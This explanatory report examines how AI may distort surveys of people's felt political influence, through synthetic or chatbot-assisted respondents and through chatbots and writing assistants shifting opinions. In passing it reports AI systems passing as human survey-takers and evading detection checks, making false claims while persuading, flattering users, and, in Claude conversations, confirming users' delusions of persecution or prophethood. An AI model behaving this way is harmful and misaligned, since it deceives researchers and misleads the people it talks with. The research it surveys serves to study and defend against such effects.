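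About 4 percent of respondents on Prolific and 40 percent on MTurk would be synthetic if every synthetic respondent failed and online humans failed as rarely as the people in the room. The Prolific figure may be close to zero, since the failure rate there wasn't clearly different from that of the people in the room. Online humans probably fail more often, because nobody stops them from looking up answers or pasting text, and this may explain why these figures are so much higher than Gordon's. Samples of 76 to 205 people per platform also leave a wide margin of error. MTurk matters less than it did, since it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

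### Counting help from chatbots

Far more people have used a chatbot on a survey at some point than use one on any given survey. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34 percent reported using AI for open-ended questions. In a mid-2025 survey of 250 people, Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) suspected chatbot help in under 10 percent of completed surveys on Prolific and over 80 percent on MTurk, but could not confirm it. It found no synthetic respondents. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 73 percent of about 1,200 Prolific respondents said they didn't use AI, and the rest said they used it for small improvements to their wording.

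Sehgal and colleagues measured ChatGPT use directly by matching the chat histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used the chatbot at least weekly, to 712,930 surveys and other tasks the workers had submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. Sixty-eight percent of the workers had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once, but only 1 percent of submissions involved it. That share didn't rise detectably over the period. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions.

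More than half of the assisted submissions, or about one in 180 of all submissions, included AI-supplied content for subjective questions, such as those about attitudes and preferences. About half involved multiple-choice answers, ratings or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's tool for spotting chatbot help doesn't check.

The estimate could be too low, because three quarters of the workers also used other AI services whose records the researchers didn't have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the study excluded workers who rarely use ChatGPT. The study is good evidence about ordinary workers but not about organized fraud, since someone who runs synthetic respondents for profit is unlikely to donate their chat history to researchers.

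### A trend without a change of mind

If c is the contaminated fraction, meaning the share of answers that come from AI, a survey will find

observed share = (1 − c) × human share + c × AI share.

Suppose 57 percent of people feel they have little control over AI, as in Pew's 2025 survey, but only 30 percent of AI-generated answers are the same (an invented figure). If AI generates 10 percent of the answers (c = 10 percent), the survey result will be 0.9 × 57 + 0.1 × 30 = 54.3 percent.

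If c was zero the year before, people would appear to have gained control, although nobody changed their mind. Contamination can also hide a real change. If the human share rises from 57 to 60 percent while c rises from 0 to 10 percent, the survey shows 57 percent both times. Even if c stays at 10 percent, the observed share rises by three points when a new AI model gives the answer 60 percent of the time instead of 30.

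The distortion is c times the gap between the AI and human shares. This table keeps the gap at 27 points and varies c.

| Contaminated fraction | Where the figure comes from | What the survey shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No contamination | 57.0% |
| 1% | Chatbot help on Prolific (Sehgal and colleagues) | 56.7% |
| 4.4% | Westwood and Frederick's audit | 55.8% |
| 10% | The example above | 54.3% |
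| 40% | MTurk, estimated from Zhang and colleagues | 46.2% |

Even the 1 percent row slightly overstates the distortion, because workers often asked ChatGPT about a single answer and did the rest themselves. Westwood and Frederick projected a distortion of 2.3 points at 4.4 percent contamination. Under the formula, AI and human answers would have to differ by about 52 points to produce that distortion, which is possible for some questions but would be unusual for most.

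Nobody knows how synthetic respondents would typically answer questions about feeling powerless. Westwood's program averaged 1.14 out of 7 on a scale measuring a wish for chaos, and it never endorsed two of the statements. AI answers might therefore express less alienation than the public's. Human fraud also biases results. *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) reports that people who rush through surveys tend to pick positive answers. Like habitual agreement, this can make them look confident or powerless, depending on how the question is worded.

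Zhang and colleagues show how AI-generated answers can change a survey's results. They asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. MTurk respondents rated it 2.33 on average, compared with 0.86 among people questioned in person. After the researchers removed everyone who failed a test for AI use, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the difference from the in-person group was no longer statistically significant. But AI use was especially likely to affect answers to this question, because people who use AI to cheat presumably see less wrong with it.

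Contamination usually weakens the effects that experiments measure. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which 10 percent AI assistance reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, the 10 percent drop expected if AI answers don't react to the treatment. They might react, though, since Westwood's program could usually infer what an experiment was testing and sometimes produced the result the researcher expected. The British experiment on AI in government used Prolific, and its findings are probably little affected if contamination there was around 1 percent.

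### Which surveys are exposed

How far AI-generated answers distort a survey depends mainly on who chooses the respondents. Anyone can apply to join an opt-in panel, and a survey with a public link doesn't even require an account. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an Australian survey that had 32 responses after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

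Pew Research Center draws its panel at random and invites people by mail, so nobody can sign up for it. Westwood thinks such samples are likely to be immune to the attack. Pew's figure on control over AI fell two points between 2024 and 2025. If the figure among AI-generated responses were 30 percent, their share of all responses would have had to rise from zero to about 7 percent to cause that fall, which is hard to imagine in such a panel. But genuine members can still ask a chatbot for help.

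Face-to-face interviews are the least exposed to AI-generated answers because the interviewer can see who is answering. The OECD's Trust Survey is more exposed because it uses online samples filled by quota, but that doesn't mean its results are contaminated.

Random selection also has a weakness, because most people ignore the invitation. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 87 percent of the selected panel members responded, but the response rate falls to 3 percent when it includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Switching from an opt-in panel to a random one therefore removes most false respondents, but nonresponse can still bias the results.

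### What each defense costs

*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available defenses and finds drawbacks in all of them. The table includes some of these defenses and adds the choice of sample.

| Defense | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people not to use AI | Almost nothing | Some use it anyway, and mentioning AI can make others suspicious |
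| Block copying and pasting | Little money, some annoyance | Doesn't stop people from retyping an answer |
| Add AI tests and record typing | Programming, less privacy, some real people wrongly excluded | Needs regular updating |
| Vet panel members across many surveys | Continuous work for the platform | The platform has to spot cheaters early |
| Supervise respondents by video | Staff time, much less privacy | Impractical for large surveys |
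| Recruit at random by mail | More money and time | Few people join, and members can still use chatbots |
| Interview face to face | Interviewers' wages and travel | Slow, and people may answer more politely |

Simple defenses against AI-generated answers have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, none seemed to use it, but fewer than five in 50 had used it without that request, so the difference could be chance. Rilla and colleagues cite a study in which up to 24 percent of participants used AI despite such a request. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on MTurk, chatbot use fell but the answers got worse.

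Researchers rarely refuse to pay for AI-assisted answers, although doing so would be an obvious deterrent. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision and whose instructions had clearly banned AI, and the workers were paid for all of them. Vetting workers may be more promising. If the platform had known in advance which 5 percent of workers used ChatGPT on the most submissions, removing them would have cut the share of assisted submissions from 1 percent to 0.4 percent.

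Detecting synthetic respondents is harder when researchers have only the text. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing text detectors did little better than chance when an AI imitated one person through a whole survey. Their own method, which looks for patterns across all of a respondent's answers, caught 28 percent of such surveys when set to wrongly flag 5 percent of humans. Applied to 900 people and 100 synthetic respondents, it would leave 855 people and 72 synthetic respondents. In the earlier example, this would raise the survey result from 54.3 percent to 54.9, still two points below the true figure.

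In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI systems each take a survey 40 times. Every system failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all, so the researchers recommend using several. Open-ended answers distinguished the systems from humans best. Most questions about felt influence are multiple choice, so a survey on the subject would need to add an open-ended question or two to benefit.

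Rilla and colleagues also doubt that cost will keep synthetic respondents away for long. The most expensive system they tested cost $1.81 per survey, but two others cost less than five cents, and those run on the researchers' own computer cost only the electricity. Zhang and colleagues are less worried, because the one program that evaded all their detection tests cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Both groups can be right, since the cheap systems were easier to catch. But someone who wants to distort a poll for political reasons doesn't need to make a profit, and both sets of costs will soon be out of date.

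Readers could at least judge a survey better if they knew how many of its respondents were human. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, co-chaired by Rothschild, recommends in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026) that researchers disclose this number. But a company can't report it accurately if it can't detect synthetic respondents.

The easiest protection is to report how wrong the result could be. In *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, Lin (2026) recommends analyses that take contamination into account. For example, suppose a researcher finds that 54.3 percent of respondents feel powerless and thinks at most 10 percent of the answers come from AI. The share of humans who feel powerless would be 49.2 percent if every AI answer were yes and 60.3 percent if every one were no. A trend smaller than that range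 could be due to contamination alone. If the researcher has good reason to think that no more than 1 percent of answers come from AI, the range shrinks to about one point.

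## Can AI change how much influence people report?

AI may change what people think before they take a survey, so keeping AI programs out of the survey doesn't guarantee accurate answers. A woman who discusses politics with a chatbot every evening may come to feel that she understands politics better, or that voting is pointless. She answers the survey honestly, and tests for synthetic respondents won't flag her.

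### Wanting less and saying less

Social scientists worried about sincere but misleading answers long before AI. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster explained adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox comes to want the grapes less without choosing to or noticing the change. Elster distinguished this from learning. Someone who moves to a city and comes to prefer it may have learned what cities are like, in which case they should still prefer the city after moving back to the village. If their preference changes back too, they were probably just adapting to what was available.

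Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that winning open disputes is only the most visible kind of power. Powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up, or shape what others want so that they never object. Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighboring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which U.S. Steel dominated, didn't act until 1962, even though the company had hardly needed to say anything. A survey in Gary in the 1950s might have found few people who felt they lacked a say over air pollution, because few had thought to demand one.

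In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Timur Kuran described how people under social pressure publicly state views they don't hold. List experiments can often uncover this. But Kuran also argued that private opinion eventually changes, because people stop hearing arguments for the hidden view. After that, a list experiment finds no gap between public and private opinion, because people believe what they say.

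AI could make people misjudge each other's views even if nobody hides anything. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about politics with and without AI. As the title indicates, AI assistance distorted readers' impressions of what the writers thought.

The standard objection to all such theories is that they let researchers overrule the people they study. In 1963 the political scientist Nelson Polsby complained that analysts who claim to know a class's "real" interests can dismiss any disagreement as false consciousness. Dismissing disagreement this way is paternalistic, and it can make a theory impossible to test. If researchers treat complaints as proof that people are powerless, and the absence of complaints as proof that someone has manipulated them, no survey result could count against the theory.

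Elster and Crenson avoid much of this problem by looking at what people want when their options change, or at what similar people want elsewhere. Felt influence is also easier to check than a person's real interests. Researchers can check whether officials act on letters from the public, and so whether a letter writer is wrong about this, without judging what she ought to want.

### How far chatbots can move opinions

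In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The models were instructed to persuade them, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the position the AI argued for. Among people who initially disagreed, the effect was 15.2 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original effect.

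The models were most persuasive when they offered a lot of facts and evidence. Telling them to do so produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the models personal information about the participant added less than half a point. But when the models offered more facts, they also made more false claims. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent.

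A chatbot can distort how much influence people feel they have without making false claims. For example, it could make someone feel less heard by citing Gilens and Page's result that average citizens have almost no influence on American policy but leaving out Enns's criticism of it.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots before elections in three countries, randomly assigning which candidate the chatbot supported. The table shows how much more likely people were to say they would vote for a candidate after talking to a chatbot that supported that candidate rather than the opponent.

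| Election | Candidate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Facts mattered here too, at least for Poilievre, whose advantage shrank to about 2.9 points when the chatbot was told to avoid using facts. The AI still influenced participants even though, according to Nature Asia (2025), they knew it would try to persuade them.

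How long the effect lasts is less certain. Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the American shift in candidate preference lasted more than a month, based on whether people whose views had moved during the conversation still held the new views later. A direct comparison of the two groups at that point found 26 percent of the original effect, which was not significantly different from zero.

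Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, say that ordinary political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. They also note that outside an experiment, people can ignore a chatbot and hear plenty of opposing messages. However, the models in these studies are now old, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can be more persuasive than skilled human persuaders.

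A rough calculation shows how far this could move a national survey. The UK AI Security Institute found that around the 2024 British election, 13 percent of eligible voters used chatbots for political information. Suppose each of them had one conversation that changed their external efficacy by 9.4 points, and that 40 percent of the change lasted. The national average would move by

0.13 × 9.4 × 0.4 = 0.5 points.

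That is much smaller than the 25-point fall in American external efficacy since 2000. More people use chatbots now, and many use them daily, so the effect could be several times larger. But chatbots would also have to push most users in the same direction, or the changes would cancel out in the average.

### Opinions that arrive while typing

The influence of a writing assistant, which suggests the next few words, is harder to notice than that of a chatbot that argues with people. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant favored one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

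Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two similar experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, participants wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some got AI suggestions that favored testing, and some read a list of the same arguments before writing without AI. On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to the pro-testing position than those who wrote alone, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

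Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted no suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with an opinionated assistant stop searching their own memory for ideas and start evaluating the ones on the screen. This may help explain the shift, since people still think about the suggestions they reject.

Most participants in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, neither warning some people about the bias beforehand nor telling others about it afterwards reduced the effect. Warnings may work better against open persuasion, perhaps because an argument from a chatbot is easier to resist than a suggestion that appears while someone is writing a sentence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against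 AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning, given to a random group before a chatbot tried to change their minds, and concluded that it helped.

These experiments measured attitudes only shortly after the writing task, so the effect may fade. But a survey that asked participants whether AI had affected their opinions would have missed most of those it did affect, because they didn't notice the influence.

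### Has anyone measured felt influence itself?

No published experiment seems to have had people use a chatbot and then measured the effect on external efficacy or on their sense of control over their lives. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions on issues, and Lin and colleagues measured preferences for candidates, along with other attitudes, including trust in AI and feelings toward parties. Other experiments measured how much control people felt over an essay or a story they wrote with AI, but that is only weak evidence of how much influence they feel they have over government. The British experiment on AI in government measured whether people felt a loss of control over the country's decisions, but its participants only read about AI.

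Studies of political chatbots meant to inform people come closer to answering this question. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave about half of 1,463 California voters a chatbot that answered questions from the official 2024 voter guide, and gave the other half the guide itself. People with the chatbot did 18 percent better on detailed questions and were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer, but their overall confidence didn't change significantly. A survey question about how well informed people feel, which is part of internal efficacy, might therefore not have detected the gain in knowledge. The gain was gone a week later, when participants took a similar quiz without help, and the chatbot had no clear effect on turnout.

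In *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), a similar chatbot did make people in California and Texas report stronger intentions to vote. They may have felt that their vote mattered more, or just that they knew what was on the ballot.

An experiment on whether chatbots change political efficacy would not be hard to design. Researchers could follow *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 American elections that listed individual and group political efficacy among its outcomes.

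Researchers should look at the spread of answers as well as the average, because AI models tend to agree with their users. In a 2026 study described in The Transmitter, 11 models endorsed users' positions nearly 50 percent more often than people did, and participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair." Such agreement might lead a user who thinks she can change her town to report more influence, and a user who thinks nobody listens to report less. The average could then stay the same although both answers had changed.

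### What Claude conversations reveal

The largest study of how AI affects people's judgment in everyday use is the one by Sharma and colleagues, which covers about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people situationally disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation can contribute to this in three ways:

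- **Reality distortion:** The AI confirms or creates a false belief, for example that a user's coworkers are conspiring against him.
- **Value judgment distortion:** The user lets the AI decide what is right or what matters, such as whether a partner is "toxic."
- **Action distortion:** The AI makes a personal decision or writes a personal message, and the user goes along with it.

Researchers can't see a user's true values in a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion. One Claude model filtered out conversations with no real potential, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe." The second model also looked for evidence that a distortion had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message. The rates of severe potential come from Anthropic's summary, and the last column is calculated from the percentages in the study.

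| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column can exceed the middle one because it also includes conversations with moderate potential. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, the highest share of any topic, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. Users mostly asked whether they were right or what they should do, and they rarely objected to the answer. The most common distortion of reality was flattery that confirmed what the user already believed, and outright invention was rare.

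These rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many people were affected. If severe reality distortion occurred at random, someone with 500 conversations a year would have about a 32 percent chance of at least one case. A small group of users probably accounts for many of the cases, but the researchers couldn't link conversations from the same person.

To gauge users' own opinions, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Approval was above average for all three kinds of potential distortion. It fell below average when users appeared to have acted on a distorted value judgment or a script, but not when they had adopted a false belief.

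The method partly guarantees lower approval of these conversations, because the AI rater often relied on expressions of regret to decide that a person's values or actions had been distorted, and people who regret a conversation are less likely to approve of it. Users who followed a script and never realized that it didn't fit their values would mostly be missing from this group, so the result doesn't show that people eventually notice bad advice about values and actions.

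People are also more likely to volunteer a rating when a conversation went very well or very badly, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. A thumbs-up measures satisfaction, not whether the user feels in control.

The automated labels are imprecise too. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but two raters picking levels at random would be that close 62.5 percent of the time. Small errors also matter more when counting something rare. If the automated rater wrongly called one in 2,500 harmless conversations severe, it would produce about 400 false cases per million, more than half of the roughly 770 reported for reality distortion. It could also have missed real cases, and people who regret a message may never tell Claude.

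Distortion potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, because the AI models changed, the people who gave feedback changed, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

The study's most extreme cases suggest that AI could raise or lower the influence people report by distorting their view of reality, although the study didn't measure how much influence they felt they had. Claude assured some users that government agencies were persecuting them, and others that they were prophets. The first group would probably report very little control over their lives and the second a great deal.

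### When the bad news is the distortion

People may also report less influence than they have, and chatbots are not the only possible cause. In the British experiment on AI in government, a warning that officials could no longer manage without AI raised participants' felt loss of control by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, although nothing about their own government had changed. If alarming news stories had the same effect on a fifth of the public, the national average for felt loss of control would rise by about 0.2 points without anyone losing influence.

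Such stories may also be true. A man may feel less in control after reading that his city uses software to assess benefit claims and that almost nobody wins an appeal, because he now understands his position better. His influence fell when the city bought the software, but a survey would show the drop only after he read about it.

As with populist campaigns, a fall in felt control alone can't show whether the coverage misled people or informed them. Survey researchers could ask what respondents have read and test their knowledge of the facts, such as whether a human reviews appeals. If felt control fell mainly among people who believe something false, the coverage probably misled them.

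### How to catch a distortion

Suppose 60 percent of benefit claimants say they could get a human to review a decision. Researchers could test this by helping a random sample of all claimants try to get a review. If only 20 percent succeeded, claimants would be overestimating their control by 40 percentage points, whatever the reason.

Researchers need to record both whether people act and what their actions achieve. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions as well as change their attitudes. If a chatbot convinces someone that petitions work, that person may report more influence and also sign more petitions. The two measures would then agree, but both would be misleading if the petitions achieved nothing.

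A chatbot user's vote counts no more than anyone else's, so using AI should make little difference to actual influence over government. If external efficacy rose from 30 to 33 among regular users and fell from 30 to 25 among people who rarely use AI, at least one group would probably be misjudging its influence, but the eight-point gap wouldn't show which one.

A difference in reported influence between regular AI users and other people might not come from AI. Regular users differ from other people in age, education and income, and their party may have just won an election. The comparison could also miss part of AI's effect, because people who avoid chatbots still read articles and hear opinions that AI helped to write.

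Researchers can avoid comparing AI users with non-users who already differ from them by paying a random half of regular users to stop for a month. Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook before the 2018 American midterm elections. People who left the site for four weeks knew less about the news but were less politically polarized.

A break from chatbots would be a good test for external efficacy, because one person's break doesn't change how the government treats the public. If people on a break felt less heard by the government than those who kept using AI, the chatbots had probably been raising their scores. The result would be harder to interpret for control over life or work, because a translator who can't meet her deadlines without AI really does have less control during the break.

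The experiment would have to be fairly large. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, reliably detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 1,600 people in each group. Some participants would use AI during the break, and a month may be too short to undo the effects of years of use. Participants would also still be affected by the AI that employers, banks and governments use.

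AI could also change what people mean by "a lot of control" without changing how they see their own situation. Asking respondents to rate the same vignettes every year would reveal this. One vignette might describe a clerk who approves an AI system's decisions all day and has no time to read the files. If respondents' ratings of the clerk's control rose from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale while ratings of their own control stayed at 3, their standards would have fallen, and the same self-rating would now mean less control.

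Vignettes won't reveal a respondent's false belief about her own position. A recruiter who wrongly thinks she chooses the candidates might accurately rate a clerk in a similar position and not see the resemblance. Giving the same vignettes to people on a break from AI and people still using it would at least show whether AI use had changed their standards for rating influence.
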